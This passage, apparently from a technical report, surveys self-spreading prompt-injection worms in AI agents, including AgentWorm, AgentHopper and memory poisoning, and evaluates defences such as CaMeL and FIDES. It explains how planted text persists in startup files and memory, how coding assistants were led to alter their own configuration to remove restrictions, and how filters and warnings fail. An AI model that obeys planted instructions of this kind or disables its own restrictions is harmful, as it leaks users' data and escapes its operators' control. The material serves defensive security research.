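A low success rate hinders a worm more than a one-time theft, because a worm keeps growing only if each infected host infects more than one other on average. At 4%, each host would have to send copies to more than 25 vulnerable assistants, and at 0.05% to more than 2,000. An injection that the attacker had tested in advance would need far fewer copies, but it would still have trouble with assistants that run on other models. During an early training run, Wallace and colleagues took attacks that GPT-Red had found against one of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer reliably, so a mixture of models could slow a worm.

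None of the July rates measures copying. A worm has to achieve its goal and also be copied, which should make success less likely. But a request to quote an email looks more innocent than a request to send a password, so a model trained to spot obvious harm might be more likely to follow it.

### Adversarial training as a remedy

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and rewarding it for resisting. Developers usually have a limited number of attacks, so the model learns to recognise those and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. GPT-Red supplies new attacks throughout training. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning were more robust than those trained against fixed attackers.

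GPT-5.6's scores are good evidence that this works, at least for attacks that resemble those used in training. The tests on tasks kept out of training suggest that some of the resistance carries over, although the model fails much more often on them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also failed six times less often than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's direct-injection benchmark. According to OpenAI, the model kept its general abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. This matters as much as the security scores for an email assistant, because it should act on some requests in emails, like Anna's.

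OpenAI produced nearly all of this evidence. It built the attacker, the defenders and most of the tests, and it used GPT-Red's attacks in both training and evaluation. Other people wrote the competition attacks, but OpenAI ran them against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red also began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so it may share blind spots with the models it attacks. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, which keeps a capable attacker away from criminals but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

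Outside evidence on newer models is thin. The contrast Xiao found between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol fits the idea that some models have learned to resist copying, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's training made the difference. Results on other companies' products measure something different. Antipov mentions a test of 11 popular AI agents in which a malicious instruction in a project file got 10 of them to run a dangerous command in at least some scenarios. Cross reports that the security company Zenity Labs found three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that could let a malicious sales form take over agents and steal customer data without a click. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August 2026. Both findings show that injections still worked on commercial products, but neither gives a failure rate to compare with GPT-5.6's.

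The more serious objection is that the training may leave out some attacks. GPT-Red is good at finding new wording, but people give it its goals. Wallace and colleagues list goals for indirect injections that include leaking data, running untrusted code and deleting files. The self-copying attacks appeared after OpenAI had added copying as a goal. The company now includes that goal in GPT-Red's training and expects later models to be more robust because they will have seen such injections. This is reasonable for similar injections, but someone had to think of the goal first. CBINEWS raises the possibility, without offering evidence, that the training could backfire and teach models to carry out such attacks less visibly.

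Robustness to GPT-Red is also little evidence of robustness to attacks like the doctored advertisement from 2024, in which an altered picture changed "spam" to "forward". GPT-Red can make images, but the ones Wallace and colleagues describe contain readable instructions, such as a receipt with a malicious web address. The advertisement's altered pixels contained none, and Wallace and colleagues treat attacks calculated from a model's internals as a separate line of research. They also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and multi-turn conversations than on other attacks.

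OpenAI doesn't claim that training will solve the problem. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved", and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker for that agent too. Gizmodo describes one successful attack, in which an email planted in a user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office message.

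In its advice on designing agents, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company has to limit what the worker can give away.

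## Worms in agents with files, memory and code repositories

In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent copied an attack into a file, where it would do nothing until another agent opened the file. This can happen quickly, because many agents keep instructions, notes and settings in files that they load at the start of every session. An outsider who gets a sentence into one of these files can influence what the agent does long after the original message is gone.

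### How a stored note becomes an instruction

Suppose Ben replaces his mail sorter with an agent that runs all day on his computer. The agent has a startup file with standing instructions and a task list with reminders, and it can edit both.

```
1  at the start of each session:
2      context = rules + startup_file + task_list
3      repeat:
4          step = model(context)
5          if step is "done": stop
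6          result = run(step)    # may read messages or edit the files
7          context = context + result
```

A single message can then have a lasting effect:

1. On Monday, a stranger posts in a group chat that the agent reads. The message looks like a change of routine and asks for a copy of each weekly report to go to another address.
2. The agent mistakes this for a team decision and adds it to the task list.
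3. The session ends, and the stranger's message disappears from the model's input.
4. On Friday, line 2 loads the task list together with Ben's own instructions. The agent finishes the report and sends the stranger a copy.

The attacker influences one decision on Monday, whether to write the note, and through it every later session. The note is still untrusted because it came from a stranger, but a plain text file doesn't record its source. A filter that checks only new messages would miss the note, as it would miss the retrieval-based worm. That worm had to wait for a search to select its email, but line 2 loads the whole task list every time.

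Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, write this sequence as

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W is a write that puts untrusted text into a file f, R is a later read that puts the file's contents into the model's input, and A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". A read by an ordinary program, such as one that checks the file's format, doesn't count as R because the text never reaches the model.

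Zha and Wang conclude that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing to it, whereas concerns about file integrity usually focus on writing. This seems slightly overstated, because the harm requires both, and their own defence protects startup files by blocking writes. But they are right that permission to read a file is no longer harmless when an agent may follow instructions in it.

### Memories that an agent saves for itself

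Agents with long-term memory usually load only the entries that seem relevant, so a planted memory may have no effect until a related subject comes up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises several experiments on this. In one, AgentPoison, attacks on three kinds of agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than 0.1% of the stored records were malicious. In another, documents and web pages led assistants to save false memories about their users. One model saved them in up to 99.8% of tests, and the agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of the tests in which they later retrieved the memory. The overall rate was lower because the agents did not always retrieve it.

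A third study found four ways for such text to enter memory. The agent may save it when asked to, when following general instructions to save useful facts, when condensing a long session, or when turning a completed task into a procedure for next time. Agents that saved and retrieved more were easier to exploit, which is awkward for developers because saving and retrieving make memory useful.

### Agents that message one another

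None of those experiments needed a worm. Worms can also spread between agents without using memory. *Prompt Infection* (2024), by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, had already shown that malicious instructions can pass directly from one model to the next when cooperating agents exchange messages. Zha and Wang point out that this kind of infection doesn't persist between sessions.

Newer systems still have this problem. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes 14 ways to attack a group of six cooperating agents, with an overall success rate of 31.2%. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the rate to 4.2%. Stored files let an infection persist, so an agent infected in one conversation can infect others days later.

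### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, first published in March 2026 as ClawWorm, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined the two in an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and use more than 50 messaging services, and it loads its startup files into the model's instructions without checking who wrote them. The project reported over 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

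The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network with a simulated chat channel. An infected agent had up to three attempts to infect another, of up to eight turns each. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm in its startup file, carried out the payload after a restart, and then passed the worm on when it received a harmless message. The payloads collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker.

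There were 50 trials of each combination of three routes, three payloads and five models, for a total of 2,250. The last row shows the averages of the five models' rates.

| Model | Saved the worm | Carried out the payload | Passed the worm on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
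| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |
| Average | 77% | 69% | 73% | 63% |

The 73% figure is more relevant to an outbreak than the best-known result, 63%, because an agent can spread the worm without carrying out its payload. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the stored command but still passed the text on. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers.

Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate. Only about 46% of trials had succeeded after the first attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have made the models look considerably safer.

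The worm's success rate also varied by route. It succeeded in 51% of trials when it directed the target to a web page, 55% when it sent its text directly, and 82% when it used a skill, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. The 82% may overstate the worm's success against real users. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skills among the scripted parts of the test, so the figure may not account for whether an agent would decide to install one.

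In a separate test, the worm was still in the startup files of all 90 infected agents after five restarts. The researchers also started 90 chains of infection, each limited to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with direct messages. A link stays the same however often agents share it, while a model gradually makes instructions vaguer as it retells them. But deleting the linked page or skill would cut off further copies.

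Zhang and colleagues name no other model for these two tests, so they presumably used their default, Minimax-M2.5, which was the easiest to infect. They describe earlier worms as limited to a single hop, although Cohen and colleagues had passed theirs along a chain of 20 simulated employees. AgentWorm's advance is to take over an agent's standing instructions, and to do so in software that people actually use.

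Its forecast of an outbreak is much weaker evidence than the trials. If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and all of them run on Minimax-M2.5, each infects

5 × 0.84 = 4.2

others per cycle at first. The paper predicts that such a worm would saturate 40,000 agents in about five cycles, but gives seven to eight elsewhere. The longer estimate fits the arithmetic better, because one infected agent would grow to only about 3,800 after five cycles (5.2⁵). Both estimates assume that every agent uses the default settings and keeps meeting new agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels would slow the worm, because people might notice the strange requests and other messages would compete for the agents' attention.

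### What stopped AgentWorm

The researchers tested three levels of written warning on four of the models, drawing on advice that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding changes to the startup file reduced it to 37%. When the strictest warning failed, the model had usually read the warning and the worm in the same file and followed the worm's instructions because they were more specific.

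Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped every payload, but 75% of agents still saved the worm and 70% passed it on. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would think the defence had worked.

OpenClaw's sandbox reduced all three rates to zero. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary container, so any change to the startup file disappears when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues needed only a few trials per combination to confirm this, because the result depends on the sandbox's design rather than the model's judgement. They didn't measure the sandbox's drawbacks, but at a minimum, Ben's agent would also lose any useful changes it made to its own instructions.

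The zero result may not cover every kind of spread, because the test for passing the worm on used a new conversation and so measured what the agent had retained. When Zha and Wang stopped an agent from writing files in one of their own experiments, it could no longer store their worm but could still pass it on. A sandbox that protects only files might likewise let an agent repeat a malicious message during the same session, as in *Prompt Infection*.

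Few people seem to use the sandbox, which is off by default. None of the 82 usable OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub enabled it. These files aren't a random sample. Most were templates or backups, and only 14 came from active deployments. Careful operators might also be less likely to publish their configurations.

The attack also worked on a second agent framework, Hermes Agent. Its scanner for malicious skills blocked the original payloads every time, but adapted versions passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Zhang and colleagues reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper, and withheld key parts of the payload.

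### A worm that crossed between frameworks

Zha and Wang looked for the same weakness in three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C while the developers work on fixes. Their analysis tool traced text from stored files into the model's input. It found 31 places where an agent could write text that a model would later read. Five fed the system prompt, which holds the agent's background rules, and 26 fed the user prompt, which normally holds the current request.

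The agents followed malicious text more often when it appeared in the user prompt. This matters to developers because a task list might seem less sensitive than a file that defines the agent's identity. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat text in the user prompt as a direct order and give more weight to whatever comes last. They report the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

The worm targeted scheduled tasks. Each framework regularly runs its agent to check whether anything needs doing, and that check loads the stored text. After the first message, nobody has to write to the agent or open anything, so the attack is zero-click in a stricter sense than EchoLeak, which took effect only when an employee asked a question. The attacker controls what the agent does during these checks, including what it sends to shared channels.

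The worm spread over three hops on each framework. It also completed a three-hop chain across different frameworks without being adapted to each one. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the text to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent did what the attacker wanted. An attacker can therefore reach a more powerful agent through a restricted one if the powerful agent trusts the restricted agent's messages.

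These results show that the attack can work, but not how reliably, because most of them are tick marks without numbers of trials. The paper reports 100% compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old and small models, without giving the number of attempts. Zha and Wang also tried to make the worm's instructions survive summarising and paraphrasing, and report an improvement without figures. They notified the developers before publication and withheld the payloads, file locations and product names. Withholding these details is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the missing trial counts.

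### AgentHopper

A coding assistant doesn't need a chat channel to receive a malicious instruction, because it reads whatever is in the project it is working on. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a worm that Johann Rehberger built to spread through git repositories. The attack runs as follows:

1. A developer's assistant reads a project containing the hidden instruction.
2. The instruction exploits a flaw in the assistant to download and run a separate program.
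3. That program adds the instruction to the developer's other projects and uploads them to GitHub.
4. Another developer downloads one of those projects, and a different assistant reads it.

The same text worked on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro because it contained different instructions for each. Three of the four assistants could change their own configuration to remove a restriction or add a tool. Rehberger regards this as a common design mistake that developers can find early by considering what an attacker might do.

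The attacker gets the assistant to run a program, and ordinary code then spreads the worm. As with the doctored advertisement, the model doesn't copy anything, so a filter that looks for copied text in the model's output would miss the spread. The usual protections for software projects could stop it. Rehberger recommends a passphrase on the keys used to upload code, and branch protection, which can prevent unreviewed changes to a project's main version.

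He gives no success rate or number of hops. To avoid an accident, he made the program ask for his approval before changing each project, so it didn't spread unattended. He had reported the flaws to the four vendors, which fixed them. *39C3*, heise online's account of his later talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, reports that many of the vulnerabilities he showed there have been fixed but the underlying problem remains.

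| | AgentWorm | Zha and Wang's worm | AgentHopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text stays | Startup file | Files loaded by scheduled tasks | Project files |
| Systems tested | OpenClaw, then Hermes Agent | Three unnamed frameworks | Four coding assistants |
| What makes the copies | The agent, by sending text or a link | The agent, by sending messages | A separate program |
| Success rate | 63% of 2,250 trials | 100% for two models, number of trials not given | Not given |
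| Hops measured | Up to 5, by design | 3 | Not given |
| Disclosure | Reported before submission | Reported before publication, names withheld | Reported and fixed |

### Restricting what the agent rereads

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, tries to break the sequence of writing, rereading and acting. The runtime, which is the software around the model, labels untrusted text and keeps the label when the text moves into a file. The model can't remove it. The central rule is

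Tainted(f) ∧ R(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny

If file f contains untrusted text and the agent still has permission to take high-risk actions, the runtime refuses to show the file to the model. Different kinds of text need different treatment:

| Text | What the runtime does |
|---|---|
| Startup and policy files | Prevents the agent from changing them while it runs |
| Ordinary files | Allows changes, but applies the rule above when the model wants to read them |
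| Notes on a current task | Lets write access expire, and bars instructions for future tool calls |
| Long-term memory | Holds new entries in a separate store until they pass checks on their type, source, authority and lifetime |
| Messages, web pages and other outside text | Lets the model read them, then blocks high-risk actions or requires approval |

This gives Ben two chances to avoid the leak. On Monday, the agent has just read a stranger's message, so it needs someone's approval to add to a list that loads automatically. If the entry gets in anyway, its label prevents the list from loading normally on Friday.

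Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the runtime checks every relevant read and action and never loses a label. The proof follows almost directly from those assumptions and doesn't show that a real system meets them. Overlooking even one way of reading a file would break the guarantee. The proof is still useful because it gives developers a list of things to check, instead of leaving them to rely on a model recognising an attack.

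In tests on Framework A, the defence blocked all the attacks demonstrated in the paper. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, test the defence on the other two frameworks, or describe an attacker who adapts to it. It reports that agents could still read files, update memory and send messages when authorised to, but it doesn't count the legitimate tasks that failed, and it postpones publishing how much delay the defence adds.

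The restriction could considerably inconvenience users of an email assistant. Every message from outside is untrusted, and sending a message counts as a high-risk action, so the assistant would need approval to answer a stranger. A coding assistant that had read someone else's project would need approval to run it. The restriction lasts until the agent starts with a fresh context or a separate check clears the text. If Ben had to approve actions too often, he might tire and start accepting them without looking, which would weaken the protection.

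### The "Order 66" analysis

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026), by the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka, considers what would have to go wrong for such attacks to cause a catastrophe. In Matsuoka's scenario, many agents contain a hidden rule. An ordinary-looking email later activates it, and the agents delete every file and backup they can reach.

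The scenario requires a malicious rule that stays in place, a trigger, an agent with enough authority, valuable targets within its reach, and a failed recovery. The rule must also reach many agents. A worm could spread it, but a popular add-on could also install it everywhere at once. Blocking messages between agents would stop the worm but not the add-on, so it wouldn't rule out the catastrophe. Backups that the agents can't change or delete would limit the damage in either case.

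Researchers have demonstrated each of the main steps. Matsuoka treats this as evidence that the whole chain is feasible, but not that it has happened or that success rates from separate experiments would hold when the steps are combined. He classifies *AgentWorm* as a controlled experiment and thinks it shows that one message can start a lasting infection over several hops in a real framework, but not that the worm could spread across the internet or that all agents are vulnerable. He found no public case of the full scenario in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

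Parts of this kind of attack have occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of the Amazon Q extension for a code editor, and it failed to run only because of a syntax error. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud infected about 323 software packages and added commands to coding agents' configuration files, so that its code ran again at the start of each session. Ordinary code copied the malware, without needing a model to follow malicious instructions.

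Matsuoka also shows why a single average can hide an outbreak. Suppose that there are two kinds of agent, some that write to shared channels and some that mostly work alone but read what the others produce. Each infected agent of the first kind infects 0.75 of its own kind and 0.40 of the other. Each of the second kind infects 0.45 of its own and 0.55 of the first. Neither group could sustain an outbreak by itself, because both 0.75 and 0.45 are below one. If a and d are the rates within the two groups and b and c the rates between them, the combined growth factor is

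ρ = (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2 ≈ 1.09

so the infection grows by passing back and forth. The rates are invented for illustration, but the point applies to offices that use several kinds of agent. Testing each kind separately could make both look safe.

### Malware that brings its own model

In all three demonstrations, the worm gets in through the victim's own assistant. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) instead brings its own model to plan each break-in, so it can attack a computer that has no assistant. When it takes over a computer with a suitable graphics processor, it installs a copy of the model there, which also does the reasoning for copies of the worm on weaker machines.

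Guan, Blanchard and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. They describe the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm found. The worm also read security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

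These results are strong evidence that a fairly small model can direct an intrusion, but they provide little evidence about application-flow steering, because the model already does what the worm's creator wants and no untrusted text has to redirect it. Training assistants to resist injections or protecting their memory wouldn't help. The defences are the same as for other network intrusions, such as fixing known flaws quickly and limiting which machines can connect to each other. Because the worm uses its own model, an AI company can't stop it by closing an account.

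The same distinction applies to the July 2026 security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Matsuoka counts the intrusion as a real autonomous attack but not as prompt injection, because the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them.

Some attacks fall between the two kinds. In August 2025, malware in the software package Nx looked for coding assistants on the computers it infected and tried to make them search for sensitive files. Like AgentHopper, it used the victims' own assistants, but it was already running on their machines, so it could start the assistants directly with permission checks switched off.

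## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing the action

In most of the attacks described so far, the model that read the hostile text also chose the application's next step. Filters and written warnings don't change that, and attackers who adapt to these defences have defeated many of them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which such attackers defeated twelve recent defences. Some designers therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and build the application so that a fooled model can't choose the action.

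### CaMeL: a planner, a reader and an interpreter

The idea goes back to a blog post by Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from an email, but worried that someone could email it instructions to delete everything. In his pattern, one model plans and uses tools without ever receiving untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

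Google DeepMind developed this into a system called CaMeL in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

Suppose Ben asks such an assistant to send Anna the room number from the latest email about the seminar. The planning model writes a short program:

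```
1  email = latest_email(about = "seminar")
2  room = reader("Which room is the seminar in?", email)
3  send_email(to = anna, body = room)
```

The assistant then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from Ben's request and a description of the tools. It never receives the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs line 1. It stores the email in a variable with two tags, one for where the text came from and one for who may read it.
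3. Line 2 passes the email to the reader, the model without tools. The interpreter stores the answer in `room` and keeps track of the fact that it came from the email.
4. Before line 3 sends anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or refuses the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm it.

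If the email contains an instruction to send Ben's tax records to a stranger, the reader may follow the instruction, but it can only produce text, which goes into `room`. No line of the program looks up tax records, and the planner can't add one because it has no access to the email's text.

The attacker can still influence what line 3 sends. Anna may receive the wrong room number, or text meant to fool her own assistant. The tags matter more when the untrusted text also supplies the address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a plan in which the reader finds Bob's address in a chat channel and the program sends a message to it. Anyone who can post in the channel can write a false address there. The program would run as planned, but the message would go to the attacker. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the message.

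CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python that excludes open-ended loops. A planner would therefore have had to set a limit on the cycle of drafting and checking that the PromptWare study's email assistant repeated endlessly.

### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, where attacks are hidden as instructions in the data that tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw completed 59 (61%), but a small share of attacks succeeded. When attacks were present, CaMeL completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 cases and SecureClaw in 356. SecureClaw's researchers had an interest in the outcome and had to adapt CaMeL's published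 code for the comparison, so CaMeL might do better in an independent test.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

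One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can read what a tool returns and adjust. So the researchers had to give CaMeL a description of each tool's output format, as CaMeL's creators had done in their own tests.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table shows how many succeeded when no agent used CaMeL, when each agent used it separately, and when the whole team used an extended version called multi-CaMeL.

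| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. The researchers warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have worked on every leading model. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the fixed plans were its only protection. Policies would protect against attacks that don't change the plan, but would probably also block more ordinary tasks.

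### How protected agents can fail together

When each agent used CaMeL separately, all the attacks that succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. The database contains a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both treat this text as untrusted, so it can't change their plans.

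The coordinator then tells a third agent to send the summary to Julie, and includes the summary in the same sentence. The third agent treats everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the outsider. Each agent has followed CaMeL's rules, but the system as a whole no longer tracks which words came from the user. Zha and Wang's worm exploited similar misplaced trust when it passed from a restricted agent to one that could run commands.

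Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the untrusted values separately. The receiving planner gets the instruction and the variable names, but not the variables' contents, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. This lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Ben's and Anna's assistants don't share an interpreter, so they can't use this method. Anna's assistant can get much the same protection by treating everything from Ben's assistant as ordinary untrusted mail.

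*CaMeLoT* addresses a different weakness. CaMeL's policies check each tool call just before it runs, so a plan may take several steps before the interpreter refuses one. Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire plan before it starts. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every possible path", so under this rule the plan must never send a direct message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. If any path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. The check assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

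### Six patterns for limited agents

Many applications don't need a planner that writes programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list and gets no results back | Outside data can't influence the choice | The model can't act on what a tool finds |
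| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its steps before reading | Outside data can't add a step | Attackers can still alter recipients and message text |
| Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | One document can't affect how the agent treats another | A document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM: the planner handles untrusted text only through variables | The planner never reads the text | The reader's answer may be false or malicious |
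| Code-then-execute: the planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Outside data can't add code | The same, unless policies check the data |
| Context minimisation: the application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the prompt can't shape the answer | The model loses details that it might have needed |

These guarantees apply only to agents with limited jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer any reliable guarantee.

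They also consider an email and calendar assistant. They expect a fixed plan to make it only slightly less useful for most requests, because the choice of steps should rarely depend on what strangers have written. If Ben asks the assistant to tell his regular collaborators about his holiday, the plan must allow for a variable number of recipients, but its steps don't change.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by researchers at Microsoft, provides some support for this in its classification of AgentDojo's tasks. The right steps depended on the data in only 5% of the office tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Unlike the assistant in the case study, Ben's original sorter runs whenever mail arrives, without a request from Ben.

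### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control enforces trust labels like those used earlier to define pipeline integrity. Before each action, it checks where the data came from and who may read it. A filter that looks only for suspicious wording can't determine either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains in its survey of such systems that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content looks harmless.

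The Microsoft researchers built an agent called FIDES on this principle. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Trusted results go to the planner directly, so it can react to more of what it finds than CaMeL's planner can. FIDES uses two main policies:

- A tool call that could do harm may run only if the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data. A developer can relax this for some arguments, such as the body of a message.
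- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read all the data behind it.

The second policy could stop the retrieval-based worm from leaking old mail. Suppose that an assistant drafts a reply to Anna from two stored emails, one between Ben and Carla and one between Ben and David. If only the people on an email may read it, the permitted readers of the reply are

{Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, David} = {Ben}

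The assistant can't send Anna a reply based on these two emails, even if it is an honest answer and no worm wrote any of it. An assistant that answers people from the user's old mail would break this policy all the time unless the user approved each exception.

In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. Averaged over the four AgentDojo environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies completed 50%. When o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, replaced GPT-4o, FIDES's lead in task completion over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

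Some of the lost tasks were unavoidable under these policies. In the banking environment, users often asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. A user might have good reasons for such a request, but the labels show only that the file is untrusted.

FIDES's formal guarantee covers information that the agent copies into a message, but not what an attacker can work out from which tool the agent used. For example, if an assistant replies only when Ben is free on Friday, a reply reveals that he is free. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) considers the loss of one such bit unremarkable, but advises reviewers to examine every point where a system weakens its guarantee to remain usable.

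*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the two designs in agents that operate a computer. The extra token use was 1.88 times for the CaMeL-based version and 29.6 times for the FIDES-based one, which calls the planner again with the full history at every step. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further than either design by letting the model that reads untrusted text use tools itself, while labels limit which calls it can make afterwards.

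### When an email has to influence the action

Ben's sorter chooses actions based on what emails say, so it can't ignore a stranger's email. The strictest solution would be to remove its sending tools before it reads anything. Dongol proves that this prevents injections from adding leaks, assuming that each injection makes a single tool call and that all calls and untrusted text pass through a trusted monitor. Removing the tools after the read is too late, because the injected call may come first. Removing them beforehand works for an assistant that only summarises mail for Ben, but an assistant that can't send after reading can't forward or reply. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call would also count as secure.

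FIDES offers a compromise. The reader can return an answer from a closed list, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives an example with three options: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, or forward the email. The planner can then use the answer to choose its next step. The researchers reason that such a short answer has no room for hostile instructions. A choice from three equally likely labels carries only

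log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

A closed list keeps an attacker from inventing an action, but the attacker can still change one valid label to another, as the doctored advertisement of 2024 did. The developer therefore still has to make every action on the list safe even when it is chosen wrongly. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES left out closed lists, so they don't show how well such lists work in practice.

CaMeL has the same gap, because its plan can contain a branch for each label and an email can determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, since every branch was already in the plan. By that definition, the 2024 advertisement could make Ben's assistant forward spam without breaking CaMeL's main guarantee.

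A safer sorter therefore has to limit what happens after a wrong label. Ben's could look like this:

```
1  when an email arrives:
2      label = reader(rules + email, one_of = ["spam", "reply", "forward"])
3      if label == "spam":
4          move_to_spam(email)
5      if label == "reply":
6          save_draft(reader("Draft a reply", email), to = email.sender)
7      if label == "forward" and forwards_today < 10:
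8          for person in bens_forwarding_list:
9              send(email.text, to = person)
```

Unlike the original sorter, this one doesn't let the model choose recipients. It also drafts replies from the new email alone, so a malicious message can't make it copy anything from Ben's older mail. Each restriction prevents something different:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What a hostile email can still do |
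|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Adding a step, such as searching Ben's files | Affect which of the three branches runs |
| Closed list of labels | Passing addresses or instructions to the handler | Turn "spam" into "forward" |
| Recipients set by Ben | Sending the email to anyone he hasn't listed | Bother the people on his list |
| No attachments | Carrying a doctored picture to the next assistant | Spread as text, if text can steer that assistant |
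| Sending limit | Flooding Ben's contacts | Use up the limit, so that useful mail has to wait |

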